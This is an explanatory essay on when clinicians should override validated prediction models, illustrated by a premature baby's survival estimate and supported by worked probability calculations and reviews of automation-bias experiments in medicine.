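The parents may still have good reasons to doubt the software's estimate. If they conceived through IVF, they know the date of conception and may know that the software has the wrong gestation. They can ask whether researchers tested the model on babies born in hospitals like theirs. Most importantly, the consultant disagrees with the estimate, so parents who hear both figures don't have to accept 80% as the expert view. They could reasonably think the risk lies between 50% and 80%.

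Parents sometimes say that their baby is a fighter. This counts as evidence of survival only if parents say it more often about babies who live than about babies who die. Parents who have watched their baby for days may notice real changes, but those are evidence that a nurse can check.

A religious mother may accept that about 80 of 100 babies like hers will die and still believe that God may save her son. She isn't disputing the model's calibration, and the consultant has no expertise to correct her belief about God.

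Parents who accept that their child has an 80% chance of dying can still hope for survival. On a common philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it while thinking it possible but not certain. A 20% chance of survival meets that condition, so parents need not persuade themselves that the figure is wrong in order to hope.

William James defended believing beyond the evidence in certain cases. His example was a climber who must leap across a gap to escape from a mountain, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can. The parents' belief does not help their son's lungs in this way. It could affect his survival by leading them to choose treatment, but they can choose treatment without the belief.

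Disbelief can also lead parents to a choice that conflicts with their own values. Suppose some parents would want treatment only if the chance of survival were at least 25%. If the true chance is 20% but they convince themselves it is 40%, they will choose intensive care that, by their own standard, is not worth the suffering. Parents whose threshold is 10% can accept the 20% figure and consistently choose treatment, although a doctor with a different threshold may think they are in denial.

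Parents also do not have to decide everything at once. *Decision-making for Parents of Children With Medical Complexities* describes parents making a series of connected decisions, guided by a picture of the child's illness that they build by caring for him and trying to understand his condition. The baby's parents could choose active treatment at birth and agree with the consultant on what would make them reconsider. Several days later, they would have evidence of how he had responded, which was not available to them or to the model when the screen showed 80%.

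## Mathematical analysis: when an override improves on the model

The argument for preemption was that a clinician should follow a model that is more accurate than she is, unless she can tell which of their disagreements she is right about. We can calculate how well she needs to be able to tell. The calculation is simplest for yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a patient will die.

### The condition for yes-or-no forecasts

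Suppose a clinician overrides the model for a share *d* of her patients and is right in a share *q* of those overrides. When there are only two possible answers and the two of them disagree, one of them must be right. Each good override therefore corrects one of the model's mistakes, and each bad one spoils a correct forecast. The change in accuracy is

*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1).

The gain from overriding is positive only if *q* is more than one half. The formula does not include the clinician's overall accuracy, so even a mediocre forecaster can improve on the model if she overrides it only when she knows something decisive. Overriding in the wrong cases can make predictions worse, even when the clinician is an excellent forecaster.

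In a hypothetical group of 400 patients, a model is correct for 85% and a clinician is correct for 75%. We assume that their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong about a patient when the model is wrong.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 255 | 85 | 340 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The clinician and the model disagree about 130 patients (32.5%), and the clinician is right about 45 of those, or 35%. If she overrides the model every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 85% to her own 75%. If she overrides it for only 16 patients, 4% of the total, and is right about 12 of them (a *q* of 75%), she corrects 12 mistakes and adds 4, so 348 forecasts (87%) are correct.

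To do this, she needs a way to tell her good disagreements from her bad ones, such as a feeling of certainty. Her 16 overrides include 12 of the 45 disagreements she was right about (27%) and 4 of the 85 she was wrong about (5%), so she must feel certain more than five times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. To break even with the model, she must feel certain nearly twice as often when she is right. If her certainty had nothing to do with being right, only 35% of her overrides would be correct, and after 16 of them she would have about five fewer correct forecasts than if she had always followed the model.

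Assuming independent errors can overstate the benefit of overrides, because a clinician and a model usually rely on some of the same facts and tend to be wrong about the same patients. Suppose both were wrong about 40 patients instead of 15, while each kept the same overall accuracy. They would then disagree about only 80 patients, and the clinician would be right about 20 of them. Even with perfectly chosen overrides, accuracy could not rise above 90%, compared with 96% if their errors were independent.

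### Broken legs

In Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, the override has a *q* close to 100%. Bishop and Trout quote the standard version in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. A formula very successfully predicts whether someone will go to the cinema each week, but anyone who learns that this person has a broken thigh bone and a leg in a cast should ignore it. The formula's developers left out broken legs because they are rare, and nobody could list every event that might keep a person at home.

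Neonatal units also have broken-leg cases. A scan might show a malformation that no baby survives, whatever the baby's weight and sex. Equally decisive good news is harder to find, because hardly anything a doctor can see at the bedside makes survival at 24 weeks nearly certain. Vigour doesn't, since half of the vigorous babies in the earlier example died.

People tend to see too many "broken leg" exceptions to prediction rules. Bishop and Trout report a generally poor record for "selective defection", which means following a rule except in cases that seem special. In several experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction rule and let them override it, sometimes after telling them that it was more reliable than experts. Participants typically found too many exceptions and did worse than the rule alone.

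Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe one such experiment. Participants had to say which candidate had won a baseball award for most valuable player. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by applying the rule every time. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested this way of combining rules and judgement in only a few contexts.

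The studies that Dawes and colleagues review also explain why such overrides fail. Like Goldberg, other researchers have separated the part of a judge's ratings that follows a fixed weighting of the facts from the rest. Even the consistent part of the rest, which might reflect intuition, was unrelated to the outcome. A judge who overrides a formula because of this part of her judgment is in effect choosing at random which cases to disagree on, and her *q* will be below one half if the formula is the better forecaster.

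According to Levy, people remain too confident in their own judgement even after being warned that other experts who thought the rule was obviously wrong were usually mistaken.

Bishop and Trout argue that when a rule is more reliable than an expert, the rule is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. This is true across all the disagreements between rule and expert, but not within every subset of them. For example, the clinician who made 16 overrides was right in 12 of them.

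Bishop and Trout accept that an expert can improve on a rule by applying a well-supported theory, particularly to a fact that the rule does not use. Otherwise they follow Meehl, who advised departing from a well-tested rule when the "situation is as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". This is good advice for someone who has only the facts in the formula, but it may be too strict for a consultant at the bedside, because the Danish nurses' worries identified higher-risk patients within the same band of the Worthing score. Extra information does not always help, however. Bishop and Trout cite studies in which people judged candidates less accurately from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone.

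Dawes and colleagues would rather put the clinician's observations into the model. They describe a study of Hodgkin's disease, then an untreatable cancer, in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had observed useful features but combined them badly. In the same way, consultants could score every baby's vigour at birth, and researchers could find out how much weight the model should give that score.

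An expert's advantage over a model may also be temporary. In a 1989 study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues report that its successor, APACHE-III, was better than doctors' judgement at predicting which intensive-care patients would leave hospital alive.

### How far a new sign should move a probability

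The yes-or-no formula does not fit the invented case well, because the consultant is not predicting that the baby will live. She wants to lower his risk of death from 80% to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence she needs:

odds of death after seeing the sign = odds of death before ÷ *k*,

where *k* is how many times as common the sign is among babies who survive as among those who die. As in the earlier example of the vigorous babies, she needs a *k* of 4. Lowering the risk only to 70% would take a *k* of about 1.7. If the model had given a risk of 95%, the consultant would need a *k* of 19 to reach 50%.

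The consultant must measure *k* among babies with the same model inputs as this one. Take 200 invented babies, all born at 24 weeks, and suppose for simplicity that the model uses only whether a baby is heavy or light for his age:

| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier babies | 80 (56 vigorous) | 20 (7 vigorous) |
| Lighter babies | 20 (4 vigorous) | 80 (8 vigorous) |
| All babies | 100 (60 vigorous) | 100 (15 vigorous) |

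Across all 200 babies, 60% of the survivors were vigorous, compared with 15% of those who died, so *k* is 4. The consultant needs a *k* of 4 among the lighter babies, because the model gives a risk of 80% only to them. Among these babies, 4 of the 20 survivors were vigorous (20%), as were 8 of the 80 who died (10%), so *k* is only 2. Of the 12 light, vigorous babies, 8 died, a risk of 67%.

A consultant who used the *k* of 4 would tell the parents 50% and be too optimistic by 17 percentage points. She would be counting weight twice, because heavier babies are more often vigorous and the model has already used weight. Part of vigour's apparent effect is therefore due to weight. The mistake is easy to make because doctors learn from experience how vigorous babies do in general, not how they do among babies with the same predicted risk.

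She could make the same mistake with several bedside signs. If vigorous babies usually have good colour, dividing the odds once for vigour and again for colour would overstate the evidence. She would need to know how much good colour lowers the odds among vigorous babies.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

The disagreement over the baby changes the decision only for parents whose threshold for wanting treatment lies between the two estimates of his chance of survival, 20% and 50%. Even these parents can decide without settling which estimate is right. Parents with a threshold of 25% give the good of treating a baby who survives a weight of 3 and the harm of treating one who dies a weight of 1. If his chance is 20%, the expected value of treatment is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. If it is 50%, the expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1. By their own values, the expected loss from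 wrongly choosing comfort care is therefore five times the expected loss from wrongly choosing treatment. They should choose treatment if they think there is more than a one in six chance that the consultant's figure of 50% is right.

Unequal harms also change the condition for a good override. If a correct override does an amount of good *G* and a mistaken one does an amount of harm *L*, overriding helps when

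*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

This equals one half only when *G* and *L* are equal. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as using a cardiac bed needlessly. She is then justified in overriding the rule to give patients a bed if she is right about more than 5% of them. To override it and send patients elsewhere, she must be right about more than 95% of them.

MacIver (2011), in a blog post about a rule of this kind, suggests letting experts add patients to those the rule admits but not remove any. Even if the experts judged badly, nobody having a heart attack would lose a place the rule had given them, and some of the added patients might be having one too. The proposal works as long as the hospital has room for the extra patients. It would not work for the baby, because neither treatment nor comfort care is a safe default.

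Software that gives a recommendation instead of a probability has a threshold built in. If a program advised comfort care for every baby with less than a 25% chance of survival, parents whose own threshold was 10% could reject its advice without disputing its prediction. Their baby's death would not show that they had been wrong, so a success rate such as *q* cannot be used to judge that kind of override.

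### When a person and a model together beat both

Researchers call it "complementarity" when a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that their joint answer can differ from both individual answers. For example, the joint estimate from the consultant and the model could be 65%.

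Whether a compromise helps depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose the model's risk estimates are typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the consultant's by 15, and that neither is too high or too low on average. If the consultant's estimate gets a weight *w* and the model's gets 1 − *w*, the typical error of the combined estimate is the square root of

(1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 15² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × 10 × 15,

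where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The table shows the result for equal weights and for the best choice of *w*:

| Correlation of errors | Error with equal weights | Error with the best weights | Best weight for the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 points | 8.3 points | 31% |
| 0.5 | 10.9 points | 9.8 points | 14% |
| 0.67 | 11.5 points | 10.0 points | 0% |

If the two errors are uncorrelated, a simple average of the estimates has a smaller error than the model's 10 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple average is worse than the model alone, and even the best weighting barely improves on the model. At 0.67, which is 10 divided by 15, the consultant's estimate should get no weight. A hospital sees only outcomes, so it could not measure these errors directly. It could still find good weights by recording both estimates for many babies and fitting a regression to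 the outcomes.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reach similar conclusions under more general conditions in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*. They start from the finding that human-AI teams fail to beat their best member in 70% of studies. They prove that combining two answers according to each side's confidence can outperform both sides only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain threshold.

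The gain also depends on how much the two sides differ in "metacognitive sensitivity", or how well each side's confidence tracks whether it is right. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises. By one approximation, it is about half as high for a choice between five diagnoses as for a yes-or-no question. Guo and colleagues' proof does not cover discussions that produce a new answer, so it does not rule out a benefit from a consultant and a colleague re-examining the baby together.

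*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also derives conditions on the correlation between human and model errors and checks them against real-world forecasting questions. Current models did not naturally meet the conditions, and prompts designed to make a model's errors run opposite to people's had limited success. These results are a reason not to assume that combining a doctor's forecast with a model's will improve on either alone, although the tests did not involve newborns.

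Double counting makes complementarity even harder to achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misuse an AI system's advice because they neglect the overlap between its information and their own. When the overlap is less than one half, a person assisted by the system does better than either alone, until the system becomes accurate enough to do better without the person. With more overlap, a weak system makes the person's judgement worse, because the misuse does more harm than the advice does good. The combination then does better than either alone only if the system is accurate enough to help but not accurate enough to do better by itself. That range of accuracy shrinks as the overlap grows, and it can disappear.

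This applies to the US calculator and PremOutcome, whose inputs a consultant already knows. Her advantage is what she has seen at the bedside, and she may lose that advantage if she mixes those observations with a second reading of the baby's weight and gestation. Experiments have tested how well radiologists combine advice with their own reading.

### A checklist for overriding a model

A clinician who is about to override a validated model can ask herself five questions:

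1. Do I know something that the model does not use? The new fact must predict the outcome among patients with the same model inputs, and preferably a colleague can confirm it. A strong feeling about the patient is not enough, although it is a good reason to look again for a fact behind it.

2. Is this patient unlike the patients in the model's data? If so, the model deserves less trust, but the clinician's own judgement may be no better. Bishop and Trout discuss using a Canadian guide to the risk of violence on offenders in India, where they knew of no test of it. They argue that a rule with a good record elsewhere is still a better bet than unaided judgement, which is equally untested there. When the stakes are high, they advise comparing the two on new cases first.

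3. Does the model have a known fault? A wrong input, such as a misdated pregnancy, calls for correcting the entry and running the model again. If the model is known to predict too many deaths, the correction should match the size of the error. The correction of about six points for the US calculator in England and Wales, for example, would not be enough to support the consultant's 50%.

4. Does the decision depend on a different outcome? A model that predicts death before discharge says little about disability. Parents who care most about survival without severe disability can accept its prediction and still need other evidence before they choose.

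5. How often have my past overrides been right? A record of 12 successes in 16 looks impressive, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. With 48 successes in 64, the range would narrow to between about 63% and 84%. Few clinicians override one model that often, so hospitals would have to pool their records. Grote and Keeling suggest using algorithms to find the kinds of patients a clinician regularly misjudges, and a hospital could audit her overrides in the same way.

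The consultant has little reason to give the parents a figure other than the model's unless she has a new fact, an unusual patient or a known fault in the model. Even then, her reason applies only to this baby. Bishop and Trout advise going back to the rule for the next case, and building proven exceptions into a better rule.

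## Controlled experiments: how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Overriding a model improves on its advice only if the clinician can tell when the model is wrong. To test this, researchers give clinicians descriptions of patients along with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Other clinicians judge the same patients with correct advice or no advice.

If doctors given wrong advice do worse than doctors given none, the advice has misled some of them. If they are compared instead with doctors given correct advice, the gap is harder to interpret, because it combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Experiments show under-reliance when doctors given very accurate advice do hardly better than doctors given none.

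### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used computerised aids. They called the two forms of the bias omission errors (missing problems) and commission errors (following wrong advice). In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. Some followed the aid even when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

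In a 2012 review of the medical evidence, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring commission errors by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. This leaves out clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found rates of 6% to 11% across medical specialties. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, doctors who would have misjudged 20 patients in 100 would misjudge about 25 after wrong advice.

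*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. Some of the harm from wrong algorithmic advice may therefore have little to do with machines, and a confident colleague might mislead a consultant just as easily.

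### Mammograms and a biased model

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Roy and colleagues report that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

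Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm, since the correct suggestions may have helped.

Advice can also harm experts' performance more than that of other clinicians. Povyakalo and colleagues studied an older program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The program raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. Averaging over all the readers would have hidden both effects.

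*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, is easier to interpret because it included cases judged without AI. In it, 457 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe well enough, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

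Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays as explanations. For the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, which should have been a warning, but these clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference from the fall without explanations could easily be due to chance. There was therefore no good evidence that the explanations helped clinicians spot bad predictions, which is a doctor's most practical reason to want them.

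### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

Language models give doctors a written argument as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

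Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The group with planted errors also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases versus 90.5%.

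These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the advice could not have misled the rest.

Even so, the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better than 73.3% without the chatbot, because no group worked unaided. The comparison group had perfect advice, which no real system provides. The trial does show that a course in critical evaluation was not enough to make the physicians reliably catch serious errors, even when they could ignore the advice.

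### A program that made its own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than those software makes on its own. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working program's own errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the program's estimate on the screen. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

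The tumour percentage matters because some genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the program, participants moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with it. This made a correct estimate wrong in 38 cases and a wrong estimate correct in 29.

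The experts were right in only 43% of the switches, and switching left them with nine fewer correct answers overall. With so few switches, the true share could be a little over half. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, as their typical distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12. Both results can be true. If 24% of the cells are tumour cells, an expert who moves from an estimate of 10% to one of 26% is much closer to the truth but now on the wrong side of the threshold. Parents deciding about a baby could face the same problem, because a model might improve estimates on average and still move an individual one across the point at which they would change their decision.

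Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but when one happened, the expert's estimate was off by an average of 28 points instead of 19. The experts also gave the program's figure more weight when rushed. More experienced experts relied on it less.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all these experiments, the participants had no chance to learn from experience that the advice was bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruiting 223 of them online for two experiments. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient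 recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
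|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

The physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and went on believing that the drug worked better for those patients. After seeing all 60 outcomes, physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5.

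The mistake is partly understandable, because the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. This difference arose only because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To notice this, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients, but she had left very few "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where recovery was equally common in every group.

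Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI system, and many probably assumed that someone had. They also did not include a group without labels. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the experiment, so the mistakes seem to come from a general difficulty in learning from outcomes. The consultant's experience on the ward has the same weakness, since a baby's death under comfort care seems to confirm a poor prediction.

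### Giving good advice too little weight

Psychologists who study advice have usually found the opposite problem. In their standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. The "weight of advice" measures how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their initial estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In many experiments with advice from other people, the average is only 0.2 to 0.3, even though two equally good judges would usually do best by averaging their estimates, which is a weight of 0.5.

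Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, ran this experiment with British general practitioners (GPs). The GPs read about invented patients with symptoms that might indicate bowel cancer and estimated each patient's risk. Then they saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated calculator that some GPs already have in their software, and could revise their own. On average, they gave equal weight to the calculator's estimate and their first one, and they were not much less willing to revise when the two were far apart.

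Whether a GP gives a calculator's estimate a weight of 0.25 or 0.5 can affect whether a patient is urgently referred. British guidance sets the threshold for urgent referral at a cancer risk of about 3%. Suppose a GP estimates the risk at 1% and the calculator's estimate is 6%. Her revised estimate would be 2.25% with a weight of 0.25 and 3.5%, above the threshold, with a weight of 0.5.

The GPs' responses varied widely around the average of one half. They kept their first estimate 29% of the time and adopted the calculator's figure 27% of the time. GPs who were told how researchers had built the calculator and how accurate it was changed their estimates no more than GPs who were not told.

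Pálfi and colleagues see their results as encouraging for the use of algorithms. But the GPs may still have given the calculator too little weight by counting its estimate equally with their own. The case descriptions contained only facts that the calculator uses, so the GPs had no equivalent of the vigorous baby or the broken leg. A GP who had the same facts as the calculator, but not its data on millions of patients, had little reason to think that her estimate added anything. This can't be checked against outcomes because the patients were invented. Equal weight would be easier to defend in a surgery, where a GP can see and examine the patient.

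Radiologists have had trouble using an AI program's predictions even when they had information the program lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested about 180 radiologists on chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the program's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not, even though the program alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

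Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, as long as radiologists made these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist alone or the program alone than to have the radiologist use the program.

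In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

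The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than the ones they gave, but they may not have seen those answers. The researchers wrote careful instructions for the model and gave it each whole case, while a physician might have asked it one narrow question, as she would a search engine. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it rewarded setting out evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does at length and a busy doctor may skip. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a better model doesn't solve the problem if doctors still can't get its answers or don't use them.

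The same doctor can both over-rely and under-rely on advice. A doctor who always goes halfway towards the advice gives too much weight to bad advice and too little to good. Rosbach and colleagues found something close to this in pathologists, who gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own first figure and 0.44 to the program's when making their final estimates. They still moved towards the program's figure when it was inaccurate, though by less. Simply urging doctors to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one of these errors but worsen the other.

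### Remedies: deciding first, signals, explanations and training

**Deciding first.** If doctors record their own judgement before seeing the advice, the advice can't influence that judgement. In a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, members of the public judged criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice impaired their judgements more when they saw it before making their own. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the same approach with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

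Deciding first is not complete protection either, since the pathologists and the GPs all did so and still moved a long way towards the advice. But the first answers also give a hospital the record it needs to compare its clinicians with a model.

**Confidence signals.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

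This is the most promising result for any of the remedies, but it comes from one small trial. The same physicians saw both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which helped. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion from three other models, so it did more than remind them to be careful. Those models may detect errors planted by a researcher more reliably than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, since language models can share the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make a physician more confident in it.

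**Withholding doubtful predictions.** Software could also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians from nine US states, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and six with it. Some saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the software replaced the predictions it was likely to get wrong with a message that the model was deferring to them. The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the model was usually wrong:

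| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing ones. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment such as antibiotics may be worse than giving one needlessly.

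Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and 2 points among those who had. Experienced users may have learned what a blank means, but they were also older and more often physicians, and the experiment was too small to separate these explanations. Real software would probably do worse overall, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and a hospital's software would have to choose without them.

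**Explanations.** The heat maps in the 2023 experiment gave no clear protection against a biased model. The pathologists could see which cells the program had counted as tumour cells, and some still accepted its errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research on convincing explanations for wrong answers, reports that experienced primary-care physicians remained as accurate as before, while medical students deferred to the wrong advice noticeably more. The physicians' result conflicts with the one from Pakistan, where qualified physicians did worse with flawed recommendations. The tasks and the doctors differed, so it would be rash to conclude that experience makes doctors immune to wrong advice.

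**Training.** Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained physicians on the same planted errors. Every physician in the Pakistani trial and the traffic-light trial had taken the course, and all 60 in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had also been trained, so these trials can't show how much training changed the physicians' behaviour. Medical schools are starting to train people earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then practised with a chatbot, and notes that little research has tested such teaching.

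### From written cases to a ward

All these experiments used written cases, images or imaginary patients, so the clinicians couldn't investigate a disagreement as a consultant normally would, by examining the patient again, asking a nurse what had changed or waiting for another blood result. The participants also knew that nobody would be harmed. They might be more careful with real patients, but on a ward they would also have less time. An experiment that lasts an hour can't show whether years of using such software would weaken a doctor's ability to judge without it.

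The share of wrong advice is a more serious problem. It was half in the Pakistani trial and the trial of the traffic light, and 30% in the mammography experiment. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by *a* percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by *b*. If a share *m* of the advice is wrong, the overall change is

(1 − *m*) × *a* − *m* × *b*,

which is positive as long as *m* is less than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

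In the 2023 experiment on respiratory failure, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The ordinary model made some mistakes too, but its effect can stand in for *a*, and the biased model's for *b*:

| Share of patients with a biased prediction | Change in clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | +2.2 points |
| 20% | about 0 |
| 50% | −4.2 points |

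If each biased prediction misled them just as badly, the same clinicians would do better with the software when 5% of its predictions were biased and worse when 50% were. The 20% break-even point is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 3% to 42%, based on the published intervals for the two effects.

The model's error rate also determines whether deferring is sensible. Suppose a doctor's yes-or-no forecasts are right for 80 patients in 100, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is wrong for 5% of patients, the two will disagree on 23 patients in 100, and the model will be right for 19 of them, so she should usually defer. If the model is wrong for half of patients, they will disagree on 50, and she will be right for 40 of them. A doctor who always deferred would be right 95% of the time in the first setting and 50% in the second. Her low score in the second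 would show that she had misjudged the model's accuracy, but it could not show that deferring to an accurate model is a mistake.

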